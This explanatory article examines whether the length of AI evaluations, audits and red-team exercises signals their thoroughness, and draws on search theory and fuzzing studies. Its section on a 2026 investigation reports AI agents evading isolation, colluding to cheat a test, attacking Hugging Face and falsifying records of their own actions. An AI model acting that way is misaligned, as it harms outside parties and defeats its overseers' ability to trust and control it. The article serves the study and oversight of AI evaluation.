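# Review speed as a signal of thoroughness in AI audits and red teaming

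## What is review speed, and what could it tell us about an AI evaluation?

Review speed, in the narrow sense, is the amount of material a reviewer covers in an hour, such as lines of code for a software inspector or pages for a referee. People also use the term loosely to mean how long a review took. Readers of AI safety reports often ask about it, and they tend to treat a short review as a warning and a long one as reassurance. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what kind of time is being measured.

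### Evaluations, audits and red teams

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, testers might give a model several hundred chemistry questions and have a program mark the answers, which produces a score and a written record, or transcript, of each exchange. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to decide why they are testing before they choose tests.

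Audits and red-team exercises both use evaluations. In an AI audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system assesses the system or its developer against stated criteria, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. Tests are only part of the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to interview staff and review release checklists and decision records, so an auditor could work for a week without prompting the system.

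Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A red-teamer might spend an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The term's scope is not settled. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attacks have blurred the line between red teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that looking for clever ways to break a model is too narrow, and that teams should also examine the incentives and development process around it. This matters when measuring review time because "a red-team exercise" could mean a program sending prompts overnight or six specialists working for a month.

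Developers do most of this work themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether its safeguards work. Outside assessors confirm claims and bring independence or expertise the developer lacks. They include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and small specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Their role is growing. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory.

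An AI evaluation usually informs the decision whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK and US government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed before launch. Buyers, insurers and regulators may later rely on the same findings. It is less clear how often anyone acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports for signs that anyone had. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed problems privately, but with so little documented in public, an outsider can rarely judge a review by what happened afterwards.

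### Why outsiders ask how long it took

Readers of a report mainly want to know how much the reviewers missed. Nobody can calculate this, because nobody has a complete list of the system's faults.

This hardly matters when a report describes a serious fault, because the reader can examine the fault. It becomes a problem when a report has few findings or none, since either a safe system or a poor search of a dangerous one could produce such a report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts red teaming as an effective way to find vulnerabilities but concedes that red teams sometimes miss them. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. A clean report is reassuring if the search would have caught nine faults in ten but barely informative if it would have caught only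 one in ten, and the two reports may look the same.

Outsiders often have little information about the search itself. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), many red-team campaigns are private and reported only as a short summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, with too little detail on method for anyone to repeat the work. A developer can easily state how long testing took without revealing trade secrets or how to carry out an attack, and readers need no expertise to understand it. So "two weeks of testing" may be the most concrete information an outsider gets.

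*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the time frame as one of three aspects of an evaluator's access, along with how deeply the evaluator can get into the model and how much the company tells them about it. The paper argues that testers with little time fall back on existing prompts and public benchmarks, while those with more can design tests for the particular model, debug them and rerun the failed ones. This should reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that go undetected.

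The value of time on its own is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Duration rises with the level, from weeks at the first to months at the second and a multiyear engagement at the third. Access and methods also increase, so the scheme doesn't show which of the three accounts for the added confidence. In their glossary, they attribute an assurance level to scope, access and methods, and do not mention duration.

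The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories about outsiders who work inside AI companies, also does not include time among its conditions. Its five conditions for credible work are independence, a range of expertise and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. The omission may not mean much, because the signatories call their list incomplete and an evaluator working inside the company may have less need to negotiate deadlines. Still, it is odd if time is supposed to be what shows that a review was sound.

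### What "time spent" runs together

Part of the difficulty is that "time spent" can refer to at least four quantities.

The testing window is the calendar time between getting access and having to report. Effort is the number of person-hours worked. The review rate is the amount of material reviewers examine per hour. The machine budget is the queries, computing power or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used in a test. It doesn't measure human time, but "we tested the model for two weeks" can easily refer mostly to machine use.

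People often use the first two interchangeably, sometimes for good reason. Charnock and colleagues say they assume constant staffing, so that a longer window means more expert hours. That is a fair simplification for a paper about what access companies should grant. But someone reading a finished report can't be sure staffing was constant, because the window only limits when people could have worked and doesn't show how many did.

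Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, review the same model. Each gets access on a Monday and must report after ten working days.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 10 working days | 10 working days |
| People | 6, full time | 1, half time |
| Effort | 480 hours | 40 hours |
| Test conversations run | 1,500 | 60,000 |
| Transcripts people read | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Hours spent reading | 300 | 30 |
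| Review rate | 5 transcripts an hour | 50 transcripts an hour |

Alder's staff read every conversation, spending twelve minutes on each. Birch runs forty times as many conversations and has a second AI model scan them for anything suspicious. Its one reviewer opens only the 1,500 that the scanner flags and spends 72 seconds on each. Both firms can truthfully write "two weeks of testing", although Alder puts in twelve times the effort and spends ten times as long on each conversation it reviews.

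Alder surely did the better job of finding some faults. If the model's bad advice is subtle and takes an expert ten minutes to recognise, Birch's reviewer is unlikely to catch it. But if the fault is blatant and appears in only one conversation out of twenty thousand, Alder will most likely never see it. Birch can expect it to come up about three times, and whether Birch catches it then depends on the scanner. So even someone who knew all four quantities would need to know what kind of fault they were worried about to judge which audit was better.

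The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science urges evaluators to weigh thoroughness against the human time and computation it requires. It wants people to read transcripts, particularly of failed or strange runs, because totals and averages can hide cases where a model misunderstood the instructions. It accepts that nobody can read every transcript in a large evaluation, and allows automated scanners as a supplement as long as people check a representative sample of the scanners' output.

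Review rate also works only when there is something to count, such as transcripts or lines of code. A red-teamer who spends three days devising an attack that nobody has tried before has no meaningful review rate, but may be the most useful person on the team.

### Thoroughness, adequacy and scope

Thoroughness is the share of a system's problems that we would expect a review to find. If a system has ten serious faults and the method would typically catch eight, the review is 80 per cent thorough, whether or not anyone can know it.

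A review is adequate if it is thorough enough for the decision that depends on it. Finding 80 per cent of the faults might be enough for a tool that drafts holiday itineraries, where users will notice the remaining faults and complain. It would probably not be enough for a system that will soon control hospital prescriptions unsupervised. Sometimes very little thoroughness is enough. If a red team finds on its first morning that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, it has done enough to inform a decision about releasing the model that day. Judging whether a review was long enough therefore requires knowing what it was for. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, gives similar advice. In UK AISI's summary, evaluators who are short of time, compute, access or expertise should first work out which results bear on a decision.

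The definition of thoroughness depends on someone deciding which problems count. A review can find nearly everything within its scope even if that scope leaves out what matters. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, describes a team that works from a predetermined list of keywords, which limits the harms it assesses. Such a team could spend six months carefully checking each keyword and still miss any harm that isn't covered by one.

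Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake an abstraction error, meaning that an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about the whole from an accurate assessment of one part. A company's flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The company may also give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the auditors have tested it. They also describe a company that defends its public interface well but the storage for the model itself poorly. A thief could take that model and run it without any of the safeguards the auditors had judged effective.

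A review can be too narrow in the question it addresses as well as in what it covers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful text appears, without testing whether the text lets a person do anything they could not have done with a web search. In all these cases, spending more hours within the same scope would make the review more thorough by its own standards but leave the decision about as well supported as before.

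### Two inferences

People who judge a review by how long it took infer either that it was inadequate because it was too fast or that it was adequate because it took a long time.

Inferring that a short review wasn't thorough takes different evidence from inferring that a long one was. The first inference assumes a minimum time below which nobody could have done the job. The second assumes that time is enough, or at least that reviewers reliably use it to search in the right places. Somebody who turned the pages of a long novel in four minutes did not read it, but somebody who kept it by the bed for a year may not have read it either. Each inference also has a milder version, in which short reviews are worse on average and long ones better. The milder version could hold across hundreds of reviews and still be a poor guide to any single one.

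It also matters which of the four quantities the speaker means. The criticism that a review was too fast is most convincing when it is about the review rate, because a person can only read and understand a transcript so quickly. It is weaker when it is about the window, because a large team with a large machine budget can do a lot in a few days. People who offer a review's length as reassurance are often referring to the window, which is the only one of the four that can grow without anyone doing anything.

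So far, we have treated time as a signal that outsiders can use to judge a finished review, because it may correlate with thoroughness, which they can't see. Once a regulator or client rewards or requires a certain number of hours, time becomes a target, and reviewers have a reason to spend those hours even if they don't search thoroughly.

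## How much time do AI evaluators get?

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model before its release. The evidence comes from news reports, testers' remarks and scattered lines in companies' documents. Nearly all of it concerns the testing window, and figures for person-hours are much harder to find. The best-documented case is from summer 2026, when three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had broken into another company's systems.

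### Testing windows before release

People who think testing windows are shrinking usually start with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had had up to six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. The sources described the testing as less thorough than before. They attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

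Both figures measure the time available for testing, and OpenAI's reply concerned how it used that time. It cited efficiency gains from automated testing, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for existing tests, since a program might rerun overnight what once took weeks, but a weaker one for tests that need new expert work. OpenAI had committed to some tests of this kind, including retraining a model on specially prepared data to see whether someone could misuse it to develop a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

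Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said that they turned up dangerous capabilities two months in. Testing that lasted a few days would have ended well before then. Still, two months isn't a minimum for every later model, because GPT-4's testers had to work out how to test such a model, and o3's testers could build on what they had learned. The same article cites a 2024 report that OpenAI allegedly sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests. That account doesn't include a number of days, but it suggests that OpenAI set the release date first and the testing had to fit in before it.

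In February 2025, a week before GPT-4.5's release, METR got access to an earlier checkpoint of the model, a version saved partway through development. Companies can give testers a head start this way, but the testers may then be examining something different from what the public gets. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for the practice in the Financial Times report, and OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Charnock and colleagues see the same difficulty with longer windows in general, because with a fixed release date a longer window has to start earlier, and a model can change a good deal in its last month before release.

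When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, METR also indicated in a blog post that it hadn't had much time to test the model, according to *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a news story on Nana Bianca's site. The complaint is somewhat credible because METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access and had little to gain by complaining publicly.

Anthropic gave outside evaluators a similar amount of time in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and add in a footnote that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The paper notes some improvement that year, including longer time frames for some evaluations and access to models' written reasoning, but still describes the time given overall as "days rather than weeks".

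For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged a wider set of outside assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early checkpoints, some of the company's own evaluation results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. This kind of help can let testers get more done in a short time. For example, testers who don't have to get past a model's refusals can start measuring its capabilities right away.

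By July 2026, some testers were again saying that they got far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also described a shortage of machine budget. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups, and the company caps how much they can send through it, so they reach the limit before they can finish a large evaluation. If five groups share a connection equally for ten days, each gets the equivalent of two days' sole use, although all five can truthfully report a ten-day window.

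More time wouldn't have solved every problem the testers raised. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built around serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have had to bid against governments and pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily and testers "have to stay on their good side."

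These accounts show that many testing windows have been very short, but they are weaker evidence that the windows have steadily shrunk. The six months for GPT-4 seem to cover all testing, including OpenAI's own, while the one-week figures for the Claude models are for particular outside groups. The people who spoke to Axios were also describing their own experience, and testers who had plenty of time would have had less reason to talk to a reporter.

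### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, began working together to cheat on the test, and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done and why.

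The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. Both sides agreed on seven questions at the start: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

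The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice because each draft of the report listed gaps in the data.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 30–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
| Transcripts available | about 80, later 285 | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| Limit on tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
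| Sampled messages traced to an agent in the transcripts | not yet checked | 3 of 15 | 99 of 100 |

The team went back a third time because the transcripts from its second visit were probably missing most of the relevant activity (see the last row). During that visit, the investigators took 15 of the agents' messages about the attack and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the author in their transcripts for only three. OpenAI later repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The team then sampled all kinds of messages and could attribute 99 of 100 to an agent in the set.

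Part of the delay was on OpenAI's side. On 3 August the team had asked for much broader data and offered to go ahead without it if speed mattered more. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. An evaluator can therefore end up with too little time because the company's staff need time too, and counting the evaluator's days won't reveal that cause.

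Even in this well-documented case, the length of the review depends on what is counted. The team reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August, four weeks later. It spent six days on site. With three people, that comes to 18 person-days, not counting the days they spent writing and revising elsewhere.

Dividing 1,300 transcripts by 18 person-days gives about 72 per person-day, or nine an hour over an eight-hour day. That sounds fast but possible. The imaginary firm Alder read everything and reviewed five an hour.

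The resemblance is accidental. Many of these transcripts ran to several million tokens. A fairly short one of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the three investigators had done nothing but read for ten hours a day, together they would have finished one transcript and most of a second. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 years of full-time work. An AI system using the highest limit OpenAI allowed could process them all in under seven minutes.

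So the figure of 72 transcripts a day doesn't show how much anyone read. It also depends on which days are counted. Most of the transcripts arrived for the third visit, when the team reran nearly all its analysis on the full set, and counting only those two days triples the rate to about 217. The rate for the agents' messages is no easier to interpret. There were more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 3,900 per person-day.

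The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches of all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, and had other agents analyse the results. People read many of the messages and some transcript passages, mostly ones the software had picked out.

A better measure of the human work would be how much of the software's output people read and checked. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR reports that the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from the searches on large joint projects, on team structures, and, during the third visit, on ways of evading security checks. The machine budget per minute grew tenfold between the first visit and the third, while the number of people reading the results stayed at three.

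The quality of the AI analysis also matters. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so one described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. They thought a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

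The team still learned a lot. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood with the same title, says the falsifications the team saw were easy-to-notice tests. The team learned of the falsifications only on its third visit, when it had more data and computing power as well as more time.

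Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigators' finished report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. Much of that length comes from unusually frank accounts of method, including what the investigators skimmed and which searches missed things. The page count doesn't show how much of the evidence people examined.

Critics have focused on the terms of the investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that it was the only outside investigation of a serious incident, and that three researchers worked on it for six days. They also object that it was limited to seven agreed questions, that the team couldn't prompt the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

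Only the first of these objections is about time, and a seventh or eighth day would not have resolved the others. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, even by its own researchers. The review was agreed to cover activity from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the team reviewed was from 7 July or later. This excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The team also had no mandate to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.

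The record on redactions is somewhat better than the terms suggest. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing more that was important to their conclusions. It did limit them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version. In an example of the dependence Chan described, they also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

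### Rules and promises about time

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the clearest number in any official framework. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, for most model evaluations. Outside testers had one week with the two Claude models.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that haven't signed can try to show compliance in other ways.

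Even for signatories, the word "most" leaves room for shorter evaluations. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories can also skip outside evaluators if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. So a one-week window for an outside group doesn't by itself prove that a signatory broke the code. The code also came out in July 2025, after Claude Sonnet 4 and before Sonnet 4.5.

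Twenty business days is only a length of time, so a company could in principle comply by giving one overworked tester a slow connection for a month. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also calls for adequate staffing, which should prevent the worst cases. They also point out that a longer window requires company staff to oversee the evaluators for longer and may delay the release. These drawbacks help explain why a week is so common when nobody insists on more.

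Most proposals for AI audits don't set a number of days. Brundage and colleagues give rough durations for their assurance levels, but otherwise call for access that is timely, deep and secure. They pay more attention to how quickly findings go out of date. A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors in their scheme would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident, so a single figure for how long the audit took would mean very little.

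AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, is also open-ended about access. Under the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question. This wording adapts to the task better than a fixed number does, but the evaluator and the company are left to argue about what is sufficient, and the company controls the access.

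American law placed few requirements on the Hugging Face investigation. Goyal and colleagues explain that California requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that the Hugging Face incident didn't qualify. OpenAI therefore decided how long the investigators could stay, as companies usually decide how long testers have before a release.

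In the autumn of 2026, attention turned to embedded evaluators, who work inside the AI companies. In its letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed calls from AI companies for such arrangements, linking to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. Embedding is attractive partly because evaluators could start work before the pre-release window. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued after the Hugging Face attack that a badly behaved model can do harm during training or internal testing. An evaluator who arrives a week before launch is too late to help prevent that harm.

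The only time limit the letter's signatories ask for is on the company, which should have a fixed period to redact findings, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control. The three investigators at OpenAI worked on the premises but had neither full editorial control nor the staff-level access the signatories call for. They had to request datasets because they couldn't access OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI reviewed several drafts before publication.

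Embedding evaluators at an AI developer would make the length of the testing window almost useless as a signal of thoroughness, because they could be on site all year and spend most of that time waiting for permission to see transcripts.

### What reports disclose about time

Most of the evaluation periods described above became public through journalists or a brief remark in a longer document. Such remarks tend to be vague. "One week" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could mean five working days or seven calendar days, and two of the groups apparently had less. The remark also doesn't include how many people each group assigned or whether they had access throughout.

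Some reports give more precise figures for the model's token budget than for the evaluators' time. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR says it allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, its largest budget up to then. The report also shows how performance changed as the model used more tokens, with only modest gains after the first 5 million. This is more informative than the length of a testing window because it shows that a larger budget would probably not have changed the result, at least with METR's methods and tasks.

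Two other disclosures in the same report affect how far to trust it: OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and METR relied on unchecked assurances from OpenAI. One assurance was that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. If that was wrong, METR could have tested for another month and still underestimated the model.

A standard form could make such details easier to find and compare. Staufer and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called "audit cards". Goyal and colleagues describe it as a framework that would standardise how evaluators report their work, including the level and type of access they had. The cards could easily list the testing window, person-hours and compute budget as separate entries.

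When AI does most of the work, as in the Hugging Face investigation, the card could also include how much of the material a person read. METR gives enough detail to show that this share was small, but it gives no figure. Calculating one would take some record-keeping, since the investigators read scattered passages and moved between transcripts, messages and the software's summaries. Without a figure, a future reader who finds "1,300 transcripts reviewed" on a card may well assume that three people read them.

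## How does time turn into problems found?

Finding faults depends partly on luck, so two equally good reviewers could each spend a week on the same model and find different faults. Search theory describes this luck mathematically. It began in a US Navy research group that needed an efficient way to detect enemy submarines during the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Its simplest formula shows why reviewers tend to find most of the obvious faults in a week but few of the obscure ones.

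### The basic formula

Suppose a system has one fault, and a reviewer would come across it on average r = 0.1 times per hour of searching, or once every ten hours. In any minute, the reviewer has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of finding the fault and a 599 in 600 chance of missing it. To miss it for a 40-hour week, the reviewer has to miss it 2,400 minutes in a row. The chance of that is (599/600)²⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, so the chance of finding the fault during the week is about 98 per cent.

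Cutting the time into smaller and smaller slices gives the exact version. The chance of missing the fault for t hours is e^(−rt), where e is a constant of about 2.718, so:

chance of finding the fault within t hours = 1 − e^(−rt)

| Rate of finding the fault | Chance within 40 hours | Chance within 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour (once in 10 hours) | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 per hour (once in 100 hours) | 33% | 98% |
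| 0.001 per hour (once in 1,000 hours) | 4% | 33% |

The chance of finding a fault depends only on r multiplied by t. A fault that is ten times harder to find needs ten times as many hours for the same chance, which is why 98 and 33 per cent each appear twice in the table.

If the system has ten faults of each kind, a reviewer would expect to find 13 or 14 of the 30 in 40 hours, including nearly all the easy ones and probably none of the hardest. In 400 hours the expected total rises to 23. Thoroughness rises from 45 to 77 per cent, but the reviewer has worked ten times as long to find only 1.7 times as many faults. The reviewer finds a fault about every three hours in the first 40 hours and about every 37 hours after that. Nearly all of the seven or so remaining faults are in the hardest group.

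### When reviewers find nothing

The same formula shows how reassuring a clean report should be. If reviewers search for t hours and find nothing, the usual convention is to rule out any rate of finding faults, r, that would have given them less than a 5 per cent chance of that result. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt ≈ 3, so the upper limit on r is about 3/t.

After 40 clean hours, the limit is 0.075 problems found per hour, or one in about 13 hours. After 400 clean hours, it is one in about 133 hours. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 clean hours, or 75 weeks of full-time work for one person.

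Doctors use a version that counts patients instead of hours. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons that if none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 5 per cent.

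The limit applies to how fast these reviewers would find something with their methods. It doesn't limit the number of faults, and it can sound too reassuring for a product with many users. If a million people use the product for an hour a day and run into a fault at the same rate as testers, once in 1,000 hours, the fault will come up about 1,000 times a day.

Treating the limit as a best guess is also a mistake. After 40 clean hours, it would mean expecting three finds in the next 40, even though the first 40 produced none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that haven't yet happened in the data, warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. It recommends starting from what people already know about the risk.

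That starting point makes a large difference. Suppose a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that a model has a serious fault which reviewers would find at a rate of 0.01 per hour. If reviewers find nothing in 40 hours, the reader's belief should fall to 40 per cent, and if they find nothing in 400, to about 2 per cent. If the rate is 0.001 per hour, the belief should fall only to 49 per cent after 40 hours and to 40 per cent after 400.

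### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that reviewers' skill is constant, but most people need time to learn an unfamiliar system. If a reviewer spends the first 30 of the 40 hours learning and searches effectively only for the last ten, the chance of finding a fault with a rate of 0.1 per hour falls from 98 per cent to 63. A clean result would also be weaker evidence, because the upper limit would be 0.3 finds per hour instead of 0.075. Reviewers who keep improving search more effectively in their later hours, so halving their time would remove more than half of their effective search.

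Attempts also have to be independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Ten testers who all try the same twenty published attacks will mostly fail in the same places, so their 400 combined hours are worth much less than the 400 in the table. In the worst case r is zero, as it is for a harm that a red team's keyword list leaves out, yet the team's 3/t limit will keep shrinking as if the team were looking in the right place. Dependence can also help, since one find often shows a tester where to look for the next.

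Finally, the system has to stay the same between testing and release. Time spent testing an early checkpoint, like the version of GPT-4.5 that METR received, counts only towards finding faults that are still there at release. Further training or repairs may add faults that nobody has looked for.

### Evidence from break-in experiments

In the 1990s, researchers in Sweden and England tried to find out whether computer break-ins follow this kind of pattern. They hoped to measure security in much the same way that engineers already estimated how long a machine would run before it failed. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations while other people went on using it. The students had ordinary accounts, and the researchers planted no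 weaknesses.

The team decided early on that elapsed time was the wrong measure, because time when nobody is attacking has no bearing on how well a system resists attack. They wanted to measure effort by combining the attacker's education, skill and experience with the time, money and other resources spent. They were unsure whether anyone could reduce all of that to one number, and they chose students of similar ability partly to avoid the problem.

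Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase they rarely succeed, and *Security intrusion process* (1997), a companion article, attributes any breach in this phase to luck. They succeed much more often once they start using standard attacks. In the last phase they have to come up with new attacks, and breaches become unlikely again.

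Within the standard phase, the attackers' working times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as the formula predicts when r is constant. An attacker who had gone ten hours without success was therefore as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who had just begun the phase. This is decent support for the formula, although it comes from students attacking 1990s computers and covers only the middle of the process. Reviewers will probably find less than the formula predicts if their time runs out during the learning phase, or if they keep going after using up the standard methods, as in the last month of a long review.

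Even here, it is hard to say what counts as an hour of work. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) interpret Jonsson's experiments as showing that two amateurs working together need about four hours per break-in. They couldn't tell whether this was the pair's combined time or the time each person spent, which would make the total eight hours. They chose eight, "somewhat arbitrarily". Their formula gives a 95 per cent chance of a break-in within twelve hours of work if the average is four hours, and a 78 per cent chance if it is eight.

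Their model also shows why the time to a first find is a poor guide to the number of faults. They applied it to an industrial control system before and after security fixes. The fixes removed 86 per cent of the known weaknesses, but only 42 per cent of those on the component that offered attackers the best route in. The estimated time to break into that component rose by just 13 to 30 per cent.

### Why each new find costs more

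Machines can search for far longer than students, so they better show what happens when time is plentiful. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for crashes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found that doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find the same bugs. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, and each additional bug might require twice as many as the last.

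For one test set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, they calculated that 512 machines could match in under a minute what one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But in tests on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of running hundreds of machines together by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs. They assumed that twice the machines would get through twice the inputs, with no time lost to coordination. Their results therefore apply equally to running one machine for longer. If each doubling of the time brings one more bug, a search that has already lasted 40 hours needs another 40 to find the next bug, but must reach 1,280 hours in total to find five more.

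Böhme and Falk's law is consistent with the basic formula, in which the chance of finding a given fault rises almost in proportion to time at first. They use essentially the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one input triggers the bug and n is the number of inputs. The number of inputs needed to find more bugs rises so steeply because a few bugs are very easy to trigger and a great many are extremely hard. The earlier example with ten faults in each group behaves similarly. If it continued with ten faults at 0.0001 per hour, ten at 0.00001 and so on, each tenfold increase in time would reveal about ten more faults. The law wouldn't hold in a system whose faults were all equally hard to find.

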